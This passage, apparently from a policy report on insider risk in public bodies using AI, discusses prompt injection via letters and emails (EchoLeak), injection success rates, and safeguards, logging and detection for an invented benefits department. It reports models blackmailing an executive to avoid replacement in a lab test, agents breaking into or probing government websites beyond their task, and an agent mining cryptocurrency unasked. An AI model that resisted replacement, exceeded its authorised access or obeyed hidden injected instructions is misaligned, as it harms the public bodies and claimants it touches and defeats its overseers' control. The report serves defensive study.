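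Computer scientists have called this kind of program a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority tricks it into acting for them. The search results appear on the caseworker's screen, so to steal them, the claimant must also get the assistant to send them somewhere the claimant can see.

The best-known demonstration of an outsider using an AI assistant's insider access came in 2025, when researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. They named it EchoLeak. An attacker needed only to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email as background and follow the instructions in it. It would then collect private information that the employee could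 access and include it in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send it to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack can work on a widely used product, but it does not indicate how often criminals try it.

If somebody had used this attack, the log would have shown an employee asking an ordinary question. An investigator who looked only at whose account had opened the files would have begun by investigating the victim. Training would have helped little, because there was no suspicious link to avoid.

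Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that this kind of theft is possible only if the assistant can read private data, read text that an attacker can write, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft. A benefits assistant has to read case files and claimants' letters to be useful, so the department should concentrate on limiting its ability to send information out, for example by stopping its answers from loading anything from outside addresses. This protects only against theft, and a hidden instruction could still make the assistant summarise a letter wrongly.

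### How well models resist hidden instructions

Developers train their models to ignore instructions in documents, and this works most of the time. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 and two rivals on a set of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
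| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Each percentage is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. Gray Swan developed and ran the test, but Anthropic published these results in its announcement of the model that did best, so the ranking deserves some caution. All three companies have since released several stronger models, and attacks probably succeed less often against the best of them.

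The difference between the columns matters more than the ranking. If these results carried over to letters, a gang that posted ten differently worded letters to a model that resists 95% of attacks would have about a one in three chance that one of them worked, for the price of ten stamps. Unlike testers, though, the gang would be at a disadvantage because it can't see what happened to the letters that failed.

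If each attempt on Claude had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some cases were much harder to break than others. A department buying an assistant should therefore ask for results on tasks like its own, for both single and repeated attempts.

Separate filters have performed worse than advertised. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks got through. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

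The UK's NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away completely. OpenAI made a similar prediction that month, comparing the problem to scams. In an older attack called SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that by making software keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. Unless somebody finds a way to separate them, it is safest to assume that some hidden instructions will work, and to limit what the assistant can do when one does.

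### The case for calling agents insiders

Attacks on AI agents can do more harm because agents make changes as well as answer questions. NCSC-IE describes a hypothetical criminal who takes over the agents that a tax authority uses to process returns, then has them switch off fraud warnings and issue large numbers of refunds. The criminal is an outsider using the agents' authority, much as a thief uses a stolen login. The claim that an agent can itself be an insider threat, with no criminal involved, is more contested.

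Pistillo, Stix and colleagues make that claim in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memo to the US government. They work for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Their argument has two premises.

AI agents have authorised access. The US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with some of the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks.

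AI models can act against the wishes of whoever deployed them. In research settings, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail and sabotaged tasks. They also make mistakes, which can expose data even when their goals don't conflict with the deployer's.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. They add that most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, so existing programmes may not cover agents.

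The premises do support a conclusion about the kinds of harm. A claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped suffers the same harm whether a caseworker or an AI agent stopped it. The argument doesn't depend on the alarming experiments and is more convincing without them. US definitions of insider threat include unwitting harm, so an agent with broad permissions and an ordinary error rate fits them in every respect except that it isn't a person.

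The premises don't show that the risks are equal in size, because neither covers how often agents go wrong. The evidence on human insiders is poor, but it includes counts of breaches, and nothing comparable exists for agents in government. The memo also suggests that the risk from AI may be higher than from people, since programmes to catch human insiders are already running. That could be true, but it depends on how often agents go wrong, which nobody has measured.

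The memo concludes with a much bigger claim, that the models themselves are now functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. But models and personnel could cause the same damage and still need quite different controls.

### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Paul Martin, a former head of the UK body responsible for personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute go through the features that distinguish one human insider from another and ask whether each makes sense for an AI system. Access does, and so does outside influence, because an attacker can manipulate a model much as a spy recruits an official. Timing partly applies, since a model may arrive with a hidden fault or start to misbehave after deployment because new data or a well-meant change to its prompt altered its behaviour.

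Intent is much harder to apply to an AI agent. Martin and Mercer locate an AI system's intent in its design, its instructions or behaviour that emerges from them, and argue that misleading output needn't mean a wish to deceive. Investigators who ask a caseworker why they opened a file may learn the motive, but an agent's explanation of its own action is more generated text and may not describe what caused the action.

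Deterrence hardly transfers from human insiders to AI agents. A data scientist who considers selling the fraud model risks her career and her freedom, but an agent has neither. The paper's nearest equivalents are to deter outsiders who might manipulate an AI system, and to decommission a system that misbehaves, which removes the problem but doesn't deter anyone. The paper also notes that nobody has settled who is responsible for an AI system's actions. A department can settle this for itself by making one named official responsible for each agent.

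An AI agent can't be vetted in quite the same way as a person. It has no criminal record, debts or old colleagues to interview, so Martin and Mercer suggest looking at test results, training data and reputation instead. An agent is easier to vet in one respect, because a department can run the same test on it thousands of times in a day.

Thousands of tests may still be too few. Suppose the benefits department gives its 6,000 caseworkers an agent that can change claims, and each caseworker gives it 20 tasks a day for 220 days a year. That makes 26.4 million tasks a year. If the department ran 10,000 tests and saw no harmful action, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 under the rule of dividing three by the number of observations. That would mean about 7,900 harmful actions a year. Ruling out more than ten a year would take nearly eight million tests without a harmful action.

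The provider may also update the model, and earlier test results then no longer describe the model the department uses. Staff don't change this abruptly. Because every copy of a model has the same weights, a fault that one caseworker finds may also be present for the other 5,999.

### Whether laboratory behaviour carries over

Most of the evidence that models act against their deployers comes from tests that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models won't necessarily behave the same way in use.

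Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in an invented company. The models had access to the company's email, which revealed that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him in more than 90% of runs. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

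Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. A model's statement about what it believes is weak evidence, but if the model had only been play-acting in an obvious test, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it said it was being tested. The experiment also weakens the claim in *I'm Sorry Dave* that an AI system is unlikely to turn hostile because its owner is about to retire it.

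Events outside such experiments look more like a task pursued too far than like blackmail. NCSC-IE cites a 2025 report from developers whose agent started mining cryptocurrency on their computers during training without being asked. They noticed because of unusual network traffic. A more serious series of incidents in 2026 involved government websites.

### OpenAI's agents on government sites

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency.

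OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". The model read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or deleted anything. The company emailed this information to the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's security team first saw the email a day and a half later.

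OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said its models had accessed Australian government sites in ways "they were not authorised to". The company named four agencies, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

The known American incidents were milder. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. The company found no use of SEC credentials and no access to non-public information. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude, failed hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national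 library and archives. The investigation, published by the research lab Transluce, also found agents probing many other government sites, often using them in unintended ways and sometimes breaking their usage policies, though the investigators could not clearly trace all of this activity to OpenAI.

These agents weren't insiders at the agencies. Services Australia had given the agent no account, so the first premise of the insider argument fails there, and an insider threat programme would have had nobody to monitor. The agency needed a public website without that flaw, as it would have against a human hacker. At OpenAI, the agent was running on the company's own systems with its permission. The same agent can therefore be an insider at one organisation and an outsider at another, so a threat model has to specify which organisation's access is meant.

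The incidents weaken the objection about laboratories, because nobody built the Medicare website to induce a model to misbehave, and the task was ordinary research. But the incidents happened during OpenAI's training and evaluation, so they don't show how often an agent with normal safeguards would exceed its authority inside a public body.

An agency's own agent would start with far more access than the one that reached Medicare. In August, former officials and security experts warned that agencies' adoption of AI, along with old systems and contractors, could open the way to accidental breaches of government networks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*. (Hugging Face is an AI company that OpenAI's models attacked earlier in the year.)

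### Recording access and intent separately

A department can act without settling whether an AI agent, or a man in Shenyang with a contractor's laptop, is "really" an insider. For each case, it can record separately whose access the attack used and who intended harm, if anyone did.

| Case | Access used | Who intended harm | Safeguards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen password | The employee's | The thief | A second login check; alerts for unfamiliar devices |
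| Bribed official | The official's own | The briber, with the official's agreement | A second person's approval |
| Threatened caseworker | The caseworker's own | The person making the threats | A safe way to report threats; a second person's approval |
| Worker hidden behind a real contractor | The contractor's | Unclear; both men deceived the employer | Checks on who is doing the work; a ban on unapproved remote access |
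| Compromised supplier | The supplier's | The supplier's attacker | Narrow connections that staff can cut off quickly |
| Letter with hidden instructions | The caseworker's, through the assistant | The letter's author | Limits on what the assistant can read and send |
| Department's own agent exceeds its task | The agent's own | Possibly nobody | Narrow permissions; human approval for serious changes |
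| OpenAI's agent at Services Australia | None; it used a public page | Nobody, as far as anyone has shown | A secure website; limits set by the agent's developer |

The department uses the access entry to decide which permissions to cut, and the intent entry to decide whom to discipline, protect or report to the police. It can usually fill in the access entry long before the intent entry. Suppose its logs show one caseworker's account retrieving 400 case files at two in the morning. The access is the caseworker's, and the department can suspend the account within minutes. The intent might be hers, or that of a thief, a gang that has threatened her children or whoever wrote a letter she summarised that afternoon. The department should therefore record the intent as "unknown" until it has found out whose it was.

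## Choosing safeguards for each kind of attacker

Once a department knows whose access an attack would use, it can choose safeguards that restrict that access. The best-known security measures do very little to stop someone who has logged in with their own account. The table below rates ten safeguards against four kinds of attacker. "Strong" means the safeguard should defeat most attempts, "partial" that it slows, limits or exposes them, and "weak" that it makes little difference. The ratings are judgements, because no public body seems to have measured how well each safeguard works against each attacker.

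| Safeguard | Outsider with no login | Outsider with a stolen login | Dishonest employee | Dishonest administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Second login check | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Limits on queries | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Least privilege | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Separation of duties | Weak | Strong for changes, weak for look-ups | Strong for changes, weak for look-ups | Partial |
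| Signed and versioned data | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Logs that administrators cannot edit | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Prompt removal of leavers' access | Weak | Partial | Strong, but only after they leave | Strong, but only after they leave |
| Vetting | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Supplier contracts | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### Safeguards that mainly stop outsiders

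Patching means installing fixes for known software flaws. An outsider with no login often needs such a flaw to get in, whereas staff rarely do. Updates to AI systems need extra care because minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, as NIST (2026) points out in a draft on securing predictive AI. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Ireland's guidelines for public bodies, advises testing each patch away from the live system first.

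A second login check, such as a code sent to the caseworker's phone, stops most people who have only her password. It doesn't stop the caseworker herself from misusing the system, or a claimant from hiding instructions for her AI assistant in a letter.

Query limits slow down anyone trying to copy a model or a database. If the benefits department let each account open 100 case files a day, a thief with one stolen login would need about 55 years to copy all two million claims. The limit wouldn't stop a caseworker who wants her ex-partner's address, because she needs only one file. An administrator could probably raise the limit. Outsiders can get round limits by using many accounts, as the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude allegedly did.

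### Safeguards that also limit insiders

Least privilege limits what any one account can do, whoever is using it. In the benefits department, the easiest permission to remove is the one that lets the supplier's 30 engineers alter the fraud model's weights. They have little reason to do so, since their job is to maintain the software. Removing the permission would reduce the number of people who can change the model from 47 to 17. The department could also split the administrators' powers, so that nobody who can change a model can also change the logs.

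The rating is only partial because people still need access to do their jobs, such as caseworkers who open case files and data scientists who edit training data. NIST's draft also applies least privilege to software, including AI agents, and suggests giving each training program its own identity instead of a shared login. This limits what an outsider can do by taking over a program and makes it easier to see who made a change.

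Separation of duties requires a second person for a sensitive task. It works well for rare and serious changes, such as releasing a model, but it cannot work for ordinary searches, because no department could have colleagues approve 120,000 of them a day. Administrators can often get round the rule by creating a second account or changing the software that enforces it.

Signing uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes too. The person who approves a model signs its hash with a secret key, and the release software refuses any file that doesn't match. This catches an outsider who tampers with a model during download and an administrator who swaps the file on the server. But it doesn't catch a data scientist who relabels old fraud cases before anyone signs the data, because the signature on the altered data will be valid.

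Keeping every version of the labels is more useful against her. The department could compare this month's labels with last month's, see all 300 changes and the account that made them, and restore the old labels in minutes.

Logs help against administrators only if the administrators can't rewrite them. The usual method is to copy each entry immediately to separate storage that blocks edits and deletions for a fixed period. Someone outside the technical team should control that storage. An administrator might still switch the logging off, so the storage system should raise an alert when entries stop arriving.

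Removing leavers' access is cheap but often goes wrong. The Akhter brothers deleted about 96 government databases after their dismissal meeting. The department should close a person's accounts before or during the dismissal meeting, then change any shared passwords and keys they knew. A second login check is no substitute, because the leaver may still have the phone that receives the code. Closing old accounts also leaves fewer for outsiders to steal.

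### Vetting and supplier contracts

Vetting and supplier contracts affect who becomes an insider. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, includes screening development staff among its basic measures. Screening can reveal a relevant conviction or a false identity. It is less useful against people who turn against their employer years later, as most known insiders did.

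A public body has to rely on the contract to protect itself against a supplier's engineers. NCSC-IE asks whether agreements set deadlines for reporting incidents and enforceable limits on using the body's data to train models. The benefits department should also require the supplier to screen and name everyone who gets an account, and to report any departure the same day. The supplier might not keep to these terms, so the department still needs to compare the list of names with the live accounts.

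### How two-person approval works for a model release

OWASP recommends giving the jobs of writing, reviewing and deploying an AI agent's instructions and settings to separate roles. The same division would suit the fraud model:

1. A data scientist proposes a change to the labels or the training code, and the system saves it as a new version under her name.
2. A program that she can't edit trains a new model from that version and calculates its hash.
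3. A second data scientist, chosen by rota, checks what has changed, compares the labels with the investigators' original decisions, and looks at the test results for each district as well as overall.
4. If satisfied, the reviewer approves that exact hash.
5. The release software confirms that the hash matches and that two different people were involved, then puts the model into use.

The procedure fails if the reviewer doesn't examine the change properly. A busy colleague who trusts the author may approve it in 30 seconds. A careful reviewer can also check the wrong thing. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would have passed the model that the data scientist sabotaged to protect her accomplices' district. An author who expects a proper check could spread 300 changed labels over 30 releases, each with ten changes that look like routine corrections. The reviewer should therefore see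 the total change since the last full audit as well as the latest batch.

Two people can also conspire, and a gang that can afford to bribe one data scientist can probably afford to bribe two. Choosing reviewers by rota makes bribery harder, because the gang can't tell in advance whom to bribe.

A program retrains the benefits department's fraud model every night, and nobody will carefully review 365 releases a year. The department should instead require approval for changes to the labels, the code and the program's settings, and let the nightly model go live automatically if it uses only approved material and passes the tests. Investigators add new labels all the time, so the software could accept those that match the investigators' decisions and hold the rest for review.

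### What a good reviewer is worth

This example uses the earlier invented rate, in which each of the 12 data scientists has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of trying to tamper with the model, and assumes that they act independently. The chance that none of them tries in a given year is 0.999 to the power of 12, or about 98.8%, which leaves about a 1.2% chance of at least one attempt. The catch rates below are also invented.

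If a reviewer catches 80% of attempts, each person's chance of an undetected attempt falls to 0.02%, and the team's to about 0.24%. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the team's chance is about 1.07%, hardly better than with no review. The next table extends the calculation to everyone who can change the fraud model, assuming that only reviewers catch attempts.

| Who can change the model | Whose changes get a review | Share caught | Yearly chance of an undetected attempt |
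|---|---|---|---|
| 12 data scientists | Nobody's | None | 1.2% |
| 12 data scientists | Everyone's | 10% | 1.07% |
| 12 data scientists | Everyone's | 80% | 0.24% |
| All 47 technical people | Nobody's | None | 4.6% |
| All 47 technical people | Only the data scientists' | 80% | 3.7% |
| All 47 technical people | Everyone's | 80% | 0.94% |
| 17, after the supplier loses this access | Everyone's | 80% | 0.34% |

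Reviewing only the data scientists' work would remove about a fifth of the total risk, because the administrators and supplier engineers could still change the model without review. The department would reduce the risk far more by reviewing everyone's changes and allowing fewer people to make them.

The department can estimate its own catch rate by planting harmless test changes and counting how many the reviewers notice. Ten tests would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. But if they caught only one, the department would know that reviewers miss most of the changes they should catch.

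### What the official texts require or advise

Four official texts cover the security of AI in public bodies, and they deal much more fully with protecting systems than with managing the people who run them.

Ireland's advisory guidelines, published on 30 June 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption*, 2026), set out seven principles with questions for each organisation to answer. Several of the questions would help against insiders, including whether the organisation keeps unalterable access logs and version histories, and whether it gets formal sign-off before deployment. But the main text never uses the word "insider", so a team that reads only the guidelines could answer every question without discussing whether a colleague might be dishonest. In the accompanying risk assessment, NCSC-IE tells public bodies to consider insider threats alongside external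 attacks, and adds that insider threats can come from unauthorised use of AI as well as from malice.

The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has firmer wording. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, although organisations have to follow it only if a law or contract makes it binding. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard requires developers to keep non-public training data inside restricted development environments and to publish hashes for model components they share. Operators must log what users do, but analysing the logs is only a recommendation, so a department could meet the requirement without anyone reading them.

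| Safeguard | NCSC-IE guidelines | ETSI standard | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | In a worked example, for the accounts that software uses | Required in development environments | Covers people, software and AI agents |
| Separation of duties | Formal sign-off, but no rule that the author and approver must differ | Silent | Not listed, but in the baseline it assumes |
| Logs | Advises logs that nobody can alter | Requires logging; silent on protecting logs from administrators | Proposes logging and regular review |
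| Leavers' access | Silent; covers accounts only when a system retires | Silent | Not listed, but in the baseline |
| Vetting | Silent | Silent | Not listed, but in the baseline |

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a general catalogue of safeguards against dangers that include hostile attacks, human error and foreign intelligence services. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. The draft overlay for predictive AI is meant for organisations that already have NIST's baseline for systems of moderate importance, which includes separation of duties, staff screening and closing leavers' accounts. The overlay itself leaves out most of the safeguards against insiders. This matters little to a US agency that has the baseline, but a council elsewhere that copied only the overlay would lack those safeguards.

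The overlays are also far from finished. The predictive overlay is still an outline from January 2026, and its examples, equipment maintenance and recruitment, are quite different from fraud scoring. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, listed nothing newer in late October. (The project took that name after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Overlays for assistants and agents are due to follow.

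The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), is voluntary. An organisation that chooses to comply must follow the provisions marked as required, according to the National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*. The code was the starting point for the ETSI standard and has the same 13 principles, so it probably has much the same gaps.

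The code's official guide, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, covers local government, and one of its examples is a council chatbot that handles planning applications. But it treats the misuse of AI systems as outside its scope, while noting that access controls and logging can reduce it. Its examples of misuse are misinformation and cyber attacks. The guide also seems to exclude cases such as a caseworker using a properly secured assistant to search for her ex-partner, although this kind of misuse is one of the most common ways insiders do harm.

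### What the safeguards cost

Two-person approval slows work down. Suppose the benefits department's data scientists make 100 changes a year that need approval, each review takes half a day, and a day of a reviewer's time costs £400, for a total of £20,000 a year. The earlier estimate put the expected loss from insider tampering at about £25,000 a year, so a good reviewer who catches 80% of it would save about £20,000, roughly the cost of the reviews, while a careless one who catches 10% would save only £2,500. Good reviews are worth more than this, because the estimate leaves out the harm to claimants, and reviewers also catch honest mistakes, which are probably far more common than sabotage.

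Waiting for a second person's approval does the most damage in an emergency, such as when the assistant is giving claimants the wrong appeal deadline. The department can let one person switch the system off or restore the last approved version, and require two people to install anything new. A single person could then interrupt the service but couldn't introduce a harmful model or prompt.

Small teams may have nobody free to review changes. When only two people understand a model, each is the other's only reviewer, and they may soon approve each other's work out of habit. A neighbouring authority could lend a reviewer, if data protection rules allow it. Otherwise the team can hold each release for two days, send a manager a list of the changes, and have an outside specialist audit the year's changes together, though these checks would catch fewer problems and catch them later.

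Strict controls can also push staff towards unapproved tools. If the official assistant refuses a caseworker's fortieth question of the day, she may turn to a chatbot on her phone. NCSC-IE asks whether organisations check for this and report what they find to the people developing the system. The benefits department could set its limits well above what an honest caseworker needs and treat a jump in complaints as a reason to raise the limits.

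### What a small local authority should do first

A hypothetical council with 300 staff and two IT administrators rents an AI assistant and has no model of its own. It should first list every account that can reach the assistant or the files it uses, including suppliers' accounts, then close the accounts nobody needs and switch on a second login check for the rest. Two people could probably do this in a week or two without knowing anything about AI. It would protect the council against stolen passwords, which are a common way into public bodies, and against former staff and suppliers' engineers whose accounts still work.

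NCSC-IE's risk assessment puts usage policies and a list of key assets first. The list of accounts covers part of that, and a one-page policy could follow in the same month, but a policy won't stop someone with a stolen password.

The council should next check that the assistant shows each person only the files they are allowed to see, then ask the supplier to keep logs that neither administrator can delete. A worked example in the Irish guidelines is a good model for the other safeguards. In it, a department of about 500 staff bans entering personal data or case files into a browser-based assistant, tests the assistant with a small group for four weeks, turns on the most detailed logging available, and checks every month that an update hasn't switched model training back on.

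The council can leave signed models and approval of model releases until later, because it has no model to release, but it should ask how its supplier handles both. It should adopt two-person approval for new administrator accounts straight away. The second approver doesn't have to be technical and could be the head of finance, because she only has to know whether the person named in the request should have that much access.

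## Detecting insider misuse and responding to it

Caseworkers need access to case files, so some misuse will get past any safeguards. The department then has to detect it, but the detection tools most security teams already use are better at catching outsiders.

Intrusion detection software compares files and network traffic with the traces of known attacks. It also looks for events that are unusual for the system, such as a login from a new country or a server that starts sending data to an unknown address. According to GAO, defenders now use AI to process this information faster. Such software has several chances to detect outsiders on their way to the data.

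Detecting insider misuse means comparing what people did with what their work required. A caseworker who looks up her ex-husband logs in at her usual desk at the usual time and opens his file between two legitimate ones, without hostile code or an unfamiliar device. The only sign of misuse is that nobody assigned her his claim, and assignments are recorded in the case-management system, not in the network traffic. One useful rule would flag any file that an employee opens without a claim, task or phone call to explain it.

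Conventional tools can still catch insiders who act at odd hours, as the police chief in Braselton did, or on a large scale. A data scientist who copied the whole training table to a personal account would look much like an outside thief.

### What AI systems add to the record

AI systems can record information that older software never had, such as a user's question in plain language. The last column of this table lists gaps to check for. Nobody seems to have measured how common these gaps are in government.

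| Record | What it can show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | What someone asked for, and sometimes why | Deleted chats, and anything typed into a personal account |
| Documents retrieved | Whose files the assistant used | The employee's name, if the assistant searches with its own account |
| Actions through connectors | What an agent changed | The letter or instruction that led to the change |
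| Edits to labels, weights and the system prompt | Who made each edit, and when | The earlier version, without which nobody can see what changed |
| Model releases | Which model was live on a given day | The model's version number in each claim's own record |

In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises organisations to map their service accounts, retrieval sources and model inputs and outputs, among other things, before anything goes wrong. In its logging guidance, CISA asks federal agencies whether they could use their logs during an attack, according to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026). The benefits department could test itself by picking one claim from last March and trying to find out which version of the fraud model scored it and which labels that version was trained on.

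Prompt logs are also sensitive because they contain claimants' details, and perhaps a caseworker's question about sick pay for depression. The department should therefore record who reads them.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of a department's 10,000 staff are misusing their access, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 9 of the 10 and about 100 of the 9,990 honest employees, so only 9 of about 109 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

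In general, if s is the share of staff misusing access, c the share of them that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are correct = sc / (sc + (1 − s)f)

The false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate here, because honest staff are so numerous.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
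| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The result also depends on how many people are misusing their access, which the department doesn't know. If 100 people were doing so instead of 10, about 48% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time is still useful. A randomly chosen employee has a 0.1% chance of being one of the ten, so a flagged employee is about 80 times as likely to be guilty. That justifies a quiet check of whether the person had a work reason, but not an accusation. If each check takes two hours, one person could finish all 109 in about six weeks. If the checks clear 90% of the honest staff and wrongly clear 10% of the guilty ones, about 8 guilty and 10 honest people remain under suspicion, so 45% of those suspicions are correct. This assumes the checks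 use different evidence from the detector, because a reviewer who only looks at the same unusual activity again will repeat many of the detector's mistakes.

A buyer should also ask what period a false-alarm rate covers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 honest staff every working day produces about 22,000 false alarms in a year of 220 working days. If the errors fell at random, it would flag 89% of those staff at least once.

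### Detection experiments and the CERT dataset

Employers rarely share real logs of insider misuse, so researchers mostly test detectors on the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University created by simulating a company's activity. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes a widely used release, r4.2, which contains about 32.8 million activities by 1,000 imaginary employees from January 2010 to June 2011. Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities by hand, spread over 70 of the employees.

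Detection scores on the CERT dataset can be very high. In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) trained a model only on honest users' sessions. The model reconstructs each user's activity, and a large error suggests unusual behaviour. On a test set combining three CERT releases, their best version caught 99.4% of the malicious users and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the others.

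But 174 of the 384 users in that test, or 45%, were malicious. In another test with 5 malicious users among 125, the model again caught them all, but only 33% to 42% of its alarms were correct. At the rates from the combined test, it would flag all ten offenders in the benefits department along with about 570 honest colleagues, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The reported accuracy of 96.6% is little help in judging this, because a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate in the department.

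*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports false alarms per day, a more useful measure for a security team. Requiring several kinds of evidence before raising an alarm cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6 on CERT release r4.2. If false alarms rose in proportion to staff numbers, a department of 10,000 would get about 63 a day. The system's F1 score for identifying insiders, which combines the share of insiders caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.675 out of a possible 1. The paper wrongly describes CERT as a real company's data.

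A detector's score can depend partly on who a person is. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied detectors that read each day's activity as text and give a high score when the text is hard to predict. The text included details of the person's job and simulated personality. The full score ranked an insider's bad day above the same person's normal day 68% of the time. Counting only the predictions about behaviour raised this to 85%. Identical actions also became harder for the model to predict when Angdembay attached another person's profile to them.

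Explanations of the alarms were no more reliable. Angdembay removed five of the model's internal features that were supposed to explain them. This made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on days of misuse than on comparable normal days. The results of further tests depended heavily on what the removal was compared with. Managers should not use such explanations as evidence in disciplinary hearings.

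In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on a newer simulation with 51 days of logs and three insiders. Models that were equally accurate in their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in false alarms at the first stage. In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to the employee's account. The weaker models noticed the attack but blamed the victim, because the login was under the victim's name. Flynt also found that requiring two separate warning signs misses careless staff who leave only one, such as a password in shared code.

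Scores would probably be lower in a real department. The CERT data predates AI assistants, so it contains no prompts or retrieved documents. Its misuse is scripted, and its simulated employees probably have more regular habits than real ones, who cover for sick colleagues and change teams. Flynt cites a comparison in which existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on a more varied simulation. Both datasets are simulated, and real logs could be harder still.

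Newer artificial data has its own problems. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 write system logs in which 1% of messages showed insider threats. The same model then beat GPT-4o at finding the threats, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the logs.

The benefits department could learn more by running a detector for a month without acting on ordinary alarms. Volunteers would carry out agreed improper searches on dummy claimants, and reviewers would check a sample of the alarms. This would give the department its own false-alarm rate and a rough catch rate for the kinds of misuse the volunteers thought of.

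### The case against heavy monitoring

More data about staff might improve detection, but monitoring everyone's messages and keystrokes exposes the private lives of thousands of honest people. It may also discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes or threats from a gang.

The most serious objection to monitoring is that managers can use it against people who report wrongdoing. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began secretly monitoring the computers of scientists who had complained that it was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency suspected them of leaking confidential business information. Its software captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. In 2012 the US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, warned agencies not to use monitoring to target confidential disclosures.

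Software would have trouble telling a whistleblower from a thief. Suppose one of the department's data scientists believes that the fraud model treats disabled claimants unfairly, and copies 2,000 scores to send to a regulator. The log shows a bulk copy being sent outside the department, as it would if she were selling the scores.

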